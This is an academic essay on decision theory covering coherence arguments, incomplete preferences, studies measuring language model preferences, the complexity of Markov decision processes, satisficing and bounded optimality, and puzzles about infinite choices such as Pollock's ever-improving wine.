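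Thornley argues that there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind often cited in writing on AI safety, which would prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain beliefs lead to a sure loss from a set of bets, restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments rest on premises that one can deny, and Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. His argument against cyclic preferences does not, so an agent with incomplete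 preferences still has a reason to avoid cycles.

Gustafsson replies that the rule looks backwards. At offer 4, the orchestra job with a bonus is no longer available, so the graduate's earlier refusal of it should not affect her choice. He considers a similar policy, which is to follow an earlier plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and finds nothing irrational in departing from the plan when one has no preference either way. But unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, the graduate gives up nothing she prefers when she follows the rule, because her past choices settle only what her preferences leave open.

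Gustafsson's argument requires only that accepting offer 4 is rationally permissible. Thornley, however, is asking what advanced AI systems will be like, so it is enough for him that such systems might reliably refuse the offer, which they could do whether or not reason requires it. The backward-looking objection therefore does little to restore the prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.

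### Does the rule complete the preferences?

Another objection is that an agent following the rule ends up behaving as if it had complete preferences. After turning down A⁺ for B, the graduate will never swap B for A, just like someone who prefers B to A.

The objection is stronger when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the graduate chooses between law and teaching or between the orchestra and teaching, and that law and the orchestra each come with a $1,000 bonus. She has no preference in either choice, so she might teach both times, which scores 6 and 5 on her two utility functions. But taking law on heads and the orchestra on tails has expected scores of 7 and 6, and she prefers that plan before the toss. Thornley's rule doesn't help, because she faces only one choice and has turned nothing down. She has to adopt the plan at the outset and then act as if she preferred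 both law and the orchestra to teaching, as someone who averaged the two utility functions would.

More generally, if an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomise among finitely many plans, then any plan it can't improve on by its own preferences maximises some weighted average of those functions. An agent that treats its whole life as one decision tree and picks such a plan will therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser. The only remaining sign of its incomplete preferences is that a plan maximising a different weighted average would have been just as acceptable.

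If the agent treats its decisions as separate problems, the gaps can show in its behaviour. The graduate might keep A when offered B, and another time keep B when offered A⁺. No complete and transitive ranking fits both choices, because A would have to be at least as good as A⁺. She does worse than if she had swapped both times, and she can avoid this only by considering the two problems together. Savage thought planning a whole life this way was beyond human power, so real agents may keep gaps that an ideal planner would in effect fill in.

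### When every behaviour maximises something

Maximising expected utility may not restrict behaviour at all. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent follows it and 0 to the rest, which gives the policy an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. By this construction, even a rock maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to lying still, and a graduate who swaps A⁺ for B and B for A maximises the one that assigns 1 to making exactly those swaps.

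This doesn't refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences over all lotteries, including many that the agent will never face. An agent that prefers whole history A to B, B to C, and C to A still violates transitivity. But an observer sees only what the agent does in the situations that arise, and the same complete history never happens twice. If outcomes can be whole histories, no observed behaviour could show that an agent isn't maximising expected utility.

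Expected utility theory makes predictions only when something restricts the outcomes or the utility functions. If outcomes are amounts of money, the Allais choices violate independence. Even then, utility could rise and fall with every cent, so economists usually also assume that it changes smoothly. Requiring a Markov reward is not enough, because a designer can reward an agent for taking whatever action a policy prescribes in each state. The reward must depend on the condition of the environment and not on the agent's actions. The available actions must also affect the expected utility that the agent can obtain, which is why attributing goals to a rock is useless.

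If the purpose is prediction, one can defend such restrictions by their results. We learn something about an agent when a short description of its goal correctly predicts many of its choices in new situations, but not when the utility function we assign it is as long as the record of its behaviour.

A standard of rationality needs a different defence. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. In one of his examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences need not be cyclic, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering makes him a coward, and he may reasonably care about that. Staying at home as a coward is then a different outcome from staying at home rather than visiting Rome. On Gustafsson's view, the professor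 can't answer the dean in the same way, by saying that he minds having paid for a contract he could have kept, because it is irrational to care about this for its own sake.

The principle is reasonable, but it requires judgments about what people may reasonably care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory. His money pumps therefore can't persuade someone who disagrees with those judgments. For example, a graduate who values staying loyal to her past refusals will describe the outcomes of offer 4 differently, so Gustafsson has to argue that her loyalty is unreasonable.

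### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models have preferences that fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They then asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other.

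They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce a cycle in 25%. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

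These results are much better evidence about cycles than about completeness. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it cannot rank two options, and one that settles hard comparisons in an arbitrary but consistent way would look decisive. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness only as a proxy for completeness. They also found evidence against the MDP as a description of how models choose. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later fitted hyperbolic discounting closely and exponential discounting poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models. Strotz showed that an agent that discounts this way can abandon its own plans.

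Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, ran a test that resembles the small-improvement test. They took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often against the same alternative after the outcome improves. The share of ladder comparisons that passed was:

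| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before answering helped at every size, but the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues interpret failures as intransitive preferences, but a model with a gap might pick arbitrarily at two neighbouring steps and happen to choose the better version less often. A large reversal would be harder to explain this way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) favours a description with several rankings. A model guided by different rankings on different occasions could contradict itself without ever having a gap.

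Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the fitted utilities affect anything besides the answers to such questions. They replicated the earlier result with seven models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges, who did not know which outcome was promised, preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. Naming a harmful cause made the work worse than naming none, so the models did not ignore what the prize would fund.

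If preferences are judgments about what is better, the models may have preferences even if they do not work harder for what they prefer. But predicting what an AI system will do takes more than consistent answers, and here the models' answers were almost no help in predicting the quality of their work.

We cannot learn from any of these experiments whether an agent ought to have complete preferences. A consistent ranking may be objectionable, as when GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that fails the ladder test may simply be making mistakes. Even if a model had stable gaps in its preferences and never lost anything by them, that would show only that such an agent is possible. Gustafsson could accept that and still say that nothing in the agent's preferences made it irrational to take the losing swap.

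## More actions than can be examined

An agent that can rank any two actions may still fail to find the best one because there are too many to examine. The graduate choosing between law and music had only a handful of offers, and her difficulty was ranking them. A writer who composes texts from tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and produce, has far more options. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, texts of 100 tokens. If the writer can rank them all, at least one must be the best or tied for best, but a computer that had examined a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

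Writing one token at a time reduces the choices at each step to 100,000, but it replaces a long list of actions with a long list of states. In an MDP, the state would have to be the whole text so far, because the right next token can depend on any earlier one. Just before the last token there are 10⁴⁹⁵ possible states, and backward induction needs a value for each.

Some problems have a structure that makes them manageable. If a text's quality were the sum of scores for neighbouring pairs of tokens, the state would need to contain only the last token. Backward induction would then take about 10¹² additions and comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a day. Nobody has such a score for jokes or proofs. At the other extreme, suppose that one text is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the only way to learn a text's value is to read it. After reading a million texts, in any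 order, the writer has a 1 in 10⁴⁹⁴ chance of having found the good one.

### How hard exact solutions are

Complexity theory studies how the time a calculation needs grows with the length of the problem's description. A polynomial-time method takes time at most proportional to a fixed power of that length, and calculations with such a method are usually considered feasible, as a rough rule. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies the main versions of the MDP in these terms. The last row of the table is a later result.

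| What the agent observes | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The state | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough, but using many processors at once probably doesn't help much |
| Nothing | NP-complete | Probably no polynomial-time method exists |
| Partial evidence, finitely many steps | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and probably harder |
| Partial evidence, no last step | Undecidable | No program can answer every case correctly |

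Partial evidence makes planning harder because a policy must cover every sequence of observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that even unlimited preparation would probably not help. Someone who had spent centuries computing the best policy would most likely have no way to store it that let her act on it quickly. This finding depends on conjectures that most researchers accept but nobody has proved.

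The undecidable question is whether any policy achieves more than a given value. With a discount factor below 1, an agent can still approximate the best value to within any margin by ignoring rewards far enough in the future. Without discounting, even approximation can be undecidable.

The first row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because a problem with a short description can have an enormous number of states. According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995), linear programming solves an MDP in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, actions and bits needed to write down the probabilities and rewards. But a machine with 100 parts, each of which either works or doesn't, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, even if its description fits on a page. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions,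 no method can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length, a result that doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Simple actions don't guarantee an easy problem either, since the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that planning can be NP-complete even when each action has only one precondition and one effect.

All of these results concern the hardest cases of each kind, so other cases can still be easy, like the text with pairwise scores. But the results rule out, or make very unlikely, a general method that would let an agent maximise expected utility whenever it could describe its problem.

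### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of rational choice should account for limited time and ability to deliberate. As Russell and Subramanian (1995) explain in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, he mostly studied satisficing, in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $400,000. The seller doesn't have to examine every option, but needs a reason to choose $400,000 rather than $300,000 or $500,000.

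Expected utility can supply the reason if examining an option has a known cost. Suppose that the values of the options are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, that examining one costs 0.02, and that the agent can always go back to the best option it has seen. If that option is worth y, another look improves on it only when the new value x is higher, so the expected improvement is

∫ from y to 1 of (x − y) dx = (1 − y)²/2.

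This equals 0.02 when y = 0.8, so another look is worthwhile only while y is below 0.8. Once y reaches 0.8 it can't fall back, because it is the best value seen so far. The agent should therefore stop at the first option worth 0.8 or more.

Each look succeeds with probability 0.2, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. The accepted option is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.8. Other aspiration levels do worse:

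| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

The net gain from searching with the best cutoff equals the cutoff itself. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, explains why. With an endless supply of identical options, the agent is indifferent between keeping an option at the cutoff and continuing to search, so the two have the same value. The total number of options hardly matters. If one in five is good enough, the search takes five looks on average, whether there are a million options or 10⁵⁰⁰.

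Weitzman's main result covers options that differ. He imagines a set of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and probability distribution over rewards. Pandora can open as many as she likes but keeps only one reward. Each box has a reservation price, the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when she has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

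The best box to open first may not be the one worth most on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Developing technology alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7, yet the firm should develop omega first. Omega has the higher reservation price, about 58.0 compared with 55.8 for alpha, because a box's reservation price doesn't depend on how far outcomes fall below it. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm needn't develop alpha at all, and if it fails, alpha is still available.

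Weitzman warned that the rule does not generalise easily. It assumes that the boxes are independent, so Pandora learns nothing about the others by opening one, and that no new boxes turn up. It also forbids her to take a box unopened. *Whether or Not to Open Pandora's Box* drops this restriction and finds that both the order and the stopping rule can change. In the uniform example, an unopened option is worth 0.5 on average, and an agent should pick one without looking if a look costs more than 0.125. At a cost of 0.2, for example, the cutoff would fall to about 0.37, so an agent that insisted on looking would do worse than one that picked at random.

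The agent must also know the distribution of values before it starts. The writer can't tell whether her tenth draft is good enough to stop at unless she has some idea of how often she writes a better one.

### Options that must be tried repeatedly

Sometimes an agent learns an option's value by using it, and earns less than it could while it searches. Murphy's gambler with several slot machines faces this kind of problem, called a multi-armed bandit. With infinitely many machines, or arms, the gambler can't try them all even once.

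Suppose first that each arm pays a fixed amount at every step, that these amounts are uniform between 0 and 1, and that one pull reveals an arm's amount. Let v be the steady payment per step that would be as good as starting afresh with an untried arm. A new arm pays ½ on average at the first step, and from then on the gambler gets the better of that arm's payment x and a fresh start worth v. With discount factor γ,

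v = (1 − γ) · ½ + γ · E[max(x, v)].

Since E[max(x, v)] = (1 + v²)/2, the solution is v = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ. The gambler should keep the first arm that pays at least 0.76 when γ = 0.9, which takes about four tries, and at least 0.91 when γ = 0.99, which takes eleven. She never goes back to a rejected arm, because the untried arms are still as promising as when she rejected it.

Real arms are usually noisy. Suppose that each pull either wins or loses, and that the arms' winning rates are uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler could drop an arm the first time it loses, unless it has already won m times in a row, in which case she keeps it for good. A new arm passes this test with probability

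∫ from 0 to 1 of pᵐ dp = 1/(m + 1),

so on average she drops m arms first, and each of them costs her exactly one loss. An arm that has passed loses at an average rate of 1/(m + 2) afterwards. Over n pulls, her expected number of losses is therefore at most m + n/(m + 2). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is about 198 losses, or less than 2% of the pulls. If n grows and m grows with its square root, the share of losses shrinks towards zero, even though she leaves almost every arm untried and no arm need be the best.

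This works because good arms are common. One arm in a hundred wins more than 99% of the time. If only one in a million won at all, 10,000 pulls would probably produce no wins, whatever rule was used to choose the arms.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Working out the cutoff of 0.8 also took time. In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from a second type, which maximises expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Applying the second type leads to a regress, which Ortega, Braun and colleagues describe in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). An agent finds it too hard to maximise U(π) over policies, so it tries to maximise U(π) − C(π) instead, where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. This difference is just another utility function over the same policies. Maximising it has its own costs, which the agent has left out, and including them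 creates a third problem.

Deciding which actions to examine is often harder than choosing an action. A chess player with one minute left might ask which lines of play to examine to find the best move she can in that time. Answering that question exactly could take much longer than choosing a move.

One reply is that expected utility theory doesn't require agents to calculate. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle specifies which acts an agent should choose, but not how the agent arrives at them. If turning left is better than turning right, turning left immediately is also better than calculating first and then turning left. An agent can arrive at the best act with little thought by following a habit, an order from someone else or an earlier intention.

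This reply separates a standard for acts from a procedure for choosing them, but it can make the standard useless as advice. In one of the textbook's examples, someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", and nothing you could say would pay more, so any other answer is a mistake by this standard. But most people could only find this answer by luck, so telling them to choose the best act doesn't help them.

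Russell and Subramanian propose to evaluate programs instead of acts. An agent consists of an architecture M, such as a particular computer, and a program l that runs on it. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility that results from running l on M in a set of environments **E** with given probabilities. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**),

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run. If a program thinks for too long, it scores badly because it acts late. The cost of deliberation is therefore already part of V, and the program doesn't need to reason about its own reasoning unless doing so improves its score. For a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, there are 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs. At least one of them has the best expected tournament result, even though none of them plays perfect chess.

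Their worked examples involve a machine that must route each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose that it has three procedures for reading addresses:

| Procedure | Running time | Expected reward if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the medium procedure is best. If the arrival time is instead uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, the slow procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone gives an expected reward of 0.21. Running the fast procedure and then the medium one earns 0.2 if the letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it arrives later, for an expected reward of 0.25. No other sequence does better. The designer makes these calculations in advance, so the machine never has to calculate how long to think.

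That leaves the designer to search an enormous set of programs. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best chess program for their computer. Restricting the search to small programs doesn't make it easy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, for partially observable MDPs that run for finitely many steps, just calculating the expected reward of one small policy is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is at least as hard.

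Asymptotic bounded optimality is a weaker standard and easier to meet. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well on complex problems as any other program does on the original machine. For the sorting machine, a designer who doesn't know the deadline can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. Whenever the deadline comes, the longest completed run had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing it in advance.

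Bounded optimality stops the regress by applying the maximisation only to the choice of program. It is a coherent standard and, unlike perfect rationality, requires only what the hardware can do. But which program is best depends on the environments and probabilities the designer has listed, and a designer with limited time may have to satisfice when choosing one.

### Putting a price on information

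Ortega and colleagues take another approach, in which the agent's choice is random and deliberation improves the odds. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose action x without further thought. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x), and the agent pays for the size of the change. Its objective is to maximise

F[P] = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and increases as they grow more different. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from Q.

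To find the best P, define

P\*(x) = Q(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) · exp(βU(x)).

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

F[P] = (1/β) · [log Z − divergence of P from P\*].

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at P = P\*. The agent should choose each action with a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(βU).

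For example, take three actions with equal priors, utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and β = 2. Their weights are e², 1 and 1, or about 7.39, 1 and 1. The best action has a probability of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, and each of the others has about 0.11. Subtracting the information term of 0.22 from the expected utility of 0.79 leaves F = 0.57. Choosing the best action with certainty would raise the expected utility to 1 but the information term to 0.55, leaving F = 0.45. When β = 0 the agent follows its prior, and as β grows it approaches ordinary maximisation.

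*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) derives the same form by setting an upper limit on the divergence, and the tightness of that limit determines β. In the example, a limit of 0.43 gives β = 2. This approach suits an agent whose capacity is fixed.

An agent can follow the rule without listing its actions. It draws an action from Q and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − U\*]), where U\* is the highest utility available; otherwise it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the best action and accepts each of the others with probability 0.14, so it needs about 2.4 draws on average. This is a randomised form of satisficing. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million policies and found that extra searching brought diminishing gains in utility. As with Weitzman's rule, the number of options matters less than how the good ones are distributed. But the agent has to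 know U\* or overestimate it. If it overestimates U\* as 2, it still chooses with the right probabilities but needs about 17 draws on average.

The rule is optimal only if the penalty on information is right. Ortega and colleagues derive the penalty from random search. An agent looking for a target that makes up a share p of the possibilities needs 1/p draws on average. They require that a smaller target carry a larger penalty, that the penalty vary continuously with p, and that narrowing the search in two stages carry the same total penalty as narrowing it at once. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies these conditions. Going from 10 draws to 100 therefore adds the same penalty as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second increase takes ten times as long if every draw takes a second.

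When each draw reduces the payoff by a fixed amount, the randomised rule does worse than Weitzman's. Suppose that the reduction is 0.02 and the agent knows that an action worth 1 exists. Drawing until it finds that action takes three draws on average and nets 0.94. The randomised rule accepts a worthless action about a fifth of the time and nets about 0.74. The formula is more convincing as a description of an agent that runs out of capacity at an unpredictable moment, and Ortega and colleagues use it this way to try to avoid the regress. Their agent tries to maximise U until something interrupts it, and only an outside observer describes it as trading utility against information.

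### The same formula in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Developers often train a model to write texts that earn a high reward, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually an earlier version of the same model. If π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model and λ the strength of the penalty, the objective is

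E[reward] − λ · (divergence of π from π_ref).

This is F with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the utility and λ = 1/β. The ideal trained model would therefore give each text a probability proportional to π_ref(text) · exp(reward/λ). Suppose the reference model gives a plain reply a probability of 50% and an unusual one 1%, their rewards are 1 and 3, and λ = 1. Training reduces the odds in favour of the plain reply from 50:1 to about 7:1, so the better reply becomes more common but is still less likely than the plain one.

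The formula also works token by token. Let the value of a complete text be its reward, and let the value of an unfinished text s be

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(βV(s followed by a)),

where the sum runs over the 100,000 possible next tokens a. The ideal model chooses each token with a probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(βV(s followed by a)). As β grows, the equation for V(s) turns into the Bellman equation for this problem, with the maximum over actions restored. Calculating V exactly would still require going through all the continuations, so training estimates the values from a sample of texts and only approximates the formula.

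Developers use the penalty largely because the reward measures quality imperfectly, and a model that maximised it without restraint could drift into strange texts that score well but read badly. They would have reason to keep the penalty even with unlimited computing power, so its justification differs from the one for a bounded agent. The shared mathematics doesn't show that a trained model is economising on deliberation.

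### Shortlists

For both the bounded agent and the language model, the prior largely determines how much search is needed. Suppose that one text in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, and that the agent draws from a prior that gives every text equal probability. The agent needs a β of about 14 and about 500,000 draws to have an even chance of ending up with a good text. If only one of the 10⁵⁰⁰ texts were good, it would need about 5 × 10⁴⁹⁹ draws. With a prior that proposed a good text one time in ten, it would need only about five. A writer with a useful sense of what to try next therefore avoids nearly all of the search before comparing any drafts.

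People often narrow their options before comparing them. In the uniform example, if the agent must decide beforehand how many options to examine, the best of k options is worth k/(k + 1) on average. When 0.02 is subtracted for each option examined, the best shortlist has six options and yields a net average of about 0.74. Examining options one at a time and stopping at the first worth at least 0.8 yields 0.80, about 0.06 more. A fixed shortlist may still be the better method if comparing options side by side is easier than judging each one alone.

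Better suggestions can make up for this. Suppose each option that comes to mind is as good as the better of two random ones, while each look still subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. Searching one at a time then yields about 0.855 on average, compared with 0.859 if the suggestions stayed random and each look subtracted only 0.01. An agent can gain about as much from generating better options as from evaluating them twice as fast.

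The process that produces the shortlist can also leave out an option the agent would have chosen. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who walks along a highway because the nicer route through the park doesn't occur to him. The park is better by his own beliefs and desires, so his choice is a mistake by the standard for acts. It is less clear whether he was irrational. If he usually thinks of good routes and reviewing every street would take longer than the walk, a bounded-optimal program might sometimes miss the park too. But he does know the park, and a brief reminder would change his route.

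## Action sets with no best member

When there are infinitely many options, there may be no best one, whereas the writer choosing among 10⁵⁰⁰ texts had a best text even if she could never find it. Suppose a contest winner receives any amount below $1,000 that she names, down to fractions of a cent as small as she likes. Whatever she names, the amount halfway between that and $1,000 would have been better. The supremum of her options is $1,000, but she can't choose it, so she can't follow a rule to take the option with the highest value, however long she thinks.

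### When a maximum exists

A best option must exist if the set of options is compact and their values are upper semicontinuous. A set is compact if every sequence of options in it has a subsequence that converges to an option in the set. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Values are upper semicontinuous if, whenever a sequence of options converges, the limiting option is worth at least as much as the limit of the values of the options in the sequence.

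To see why this is enough, take a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to an option in the set. By upper semicontinuity, that option is worth at least the supremum, so it is a best option.

The contest has no best option because the winner can name amounts as close to $1,000 as she likes, but not $1,000 itself. There would also be no best option if she could name any whole number of dollars, because the set of amounts would be unbounded. If she could name any amount up to and including $1,000, but got nothing for naming exactly $1,000, the set would be compact. There would still be no best option, because the value would drop from nearly $1,000 to zero at the limit.

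When no action attains the supremum, an agent can still aim to get within some margin of it. In a discounted MDP with bounded rewards, it can do this one step at a time. If every action falls short of the supremum in the Bellman equation by at most δ, the total loss is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). The factory owner who can repair her machine for 5 + 1/n, with γ = 0.9, loses at most 0.1 by always paying 5.01. This bound does not hold without discounting.

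### A wine that keeps improving

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Most fine wines improve for a while and then go bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, and the puzzle is when to drink it.

As an MDP, the problem has one state for each day on which the bottle is still closed, with two actions in each state. Opening the bottle on day n yields n/(n + 1) and ends the process. Waiting yields nothing and leads to day n + 1. The owner can earn ½ on day 1, 0.99 on day 99, and as close to 1 as she likes by waiting long enough. Without discounting, the optimal value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it.

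The Bellman equation is

V(n) = the larger of n/(n + 1) and V(n + 1),

and V(n) = 1 for every n is a solution. On any day, opening the bottle is worth less than 1 and waiting is worth exactly 1, so waiting always looks better. But a policy that takes the better-looking action every day never opens the bottle. It earns 0, the worst possible result.

The earlier proof that such a policy is optimal required the value of the state after n steps, multiplied by γⁿ, to shrink towards zero. When γ = 1, this product stays at 1 for ever, and the drinker never receives that value. The equation also no longer has a unique solution, since V(n) = 7 for every n satisfies it too, although no bottle is ever worth 7.

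With γ = 0.9 there is a best day:

| Day opened | Value without discounting | Value on day 1 at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.547 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

She should open the bottle on day 3. In general, waiting one more day is better when γ(n + 1)/(n + 2) is greater than n/(n + 1), which simplifies to (n + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9999, days 99 and 100 tie for best. As γ approaches 1, the best day gets later and later. In a finite MDP, by contrast, some deterministic stationary policy remains optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

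Two actions a day, opening the bottle or waiting, are enough to leave an agent with no best policy. Each day's action set has a best member, but there are infinitely many policies, one for opening on each day and one for never opening. As n grows, the policy "open on day n" agrees with "never open" for longer, so "never open" is the limit of these policies. Without discounting, their values rise towards 1, but the value drops to 0 at the limit. At γ = 0.9 there is no drop, because opening the bottle in the distant future is worth almost nothing.

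Even an agent that only wants to reach a certain state may have no optimal strategy when there are infinitely many states, as Mayr and Munday (2022) note in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*. For example, suppose that a bottle opened on day n is perfect with probability n/(n + 1) and otherwise vinegar. Someone who wants the best chance of a perfect bottle again has no best day to open it, because waiting one more day always improves the chance.

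### The trust and the apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, cite Landesman (1995) for a realistic variant of such puzzles. In it, someone has put money into a charitable trust, and when she ends the trust, the income will go to an organisation that fights famine and poverty. She expects the money to grow somewhat faster than famine and poverty do.

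Suppose the fund grows by 5% a year and the need by 3%. Each year of waiting multiplies the good she can do by 1.05/1.03, or about 1.019, and after a century the trust could do nearly seven times as much good as today. Every year she has the same reason to wait another year, but if she always waits, the trust never helps anyone.

Discounting does not reliably solve this problem. If there is a 3% chance each year that the trust loses everything, each year of waiting multiplies the expected good by about 0.99, so she should end the trust immediately. If the risk is 1%, the multiplier is about 1.009, and waiting is again always better. Any discount factor below 1 eventually outweighs the wine's improvement because its quality never exceeds 1, but the trust's value grows without limit, and a discount factor above 0.981 never outweighs that growth.

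In the puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues analyse most closely, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve's first priority is to stay in the Garden of Eden, and her second is to eat as much of the apple as possible. She may take any finite number of pieces, but must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Satan points out that she should take piece 1 whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many others, she can add piece 1 and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same holds for every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

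If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument is invalid. It would work in a finite problem. For example, if a pair of green trousers improves every outfit in someone's wardrobe, the best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best set of pieces, since she can improve any finite set by adding another piece. So it doesn't follow that she should choose a set that includes piece 1.

Now suppose Eve decides about one piece at a time, speeding up so that she finishes within an hour. If she is sure that no choice affects her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for her. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, and Eve is better off with piece 37 whatever they do. The same is true of every other adviser, so each is right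 to take a piece, even though Eve is expelled as a result.

The result can be even worse. A man in Purgatory is offered two days in Heaven later if he spends the next day in Hell. He gets the same offer every evening and always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues think his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They devised Eve's case to rule out this mistake, since each piece is worth taking whatever she does later.

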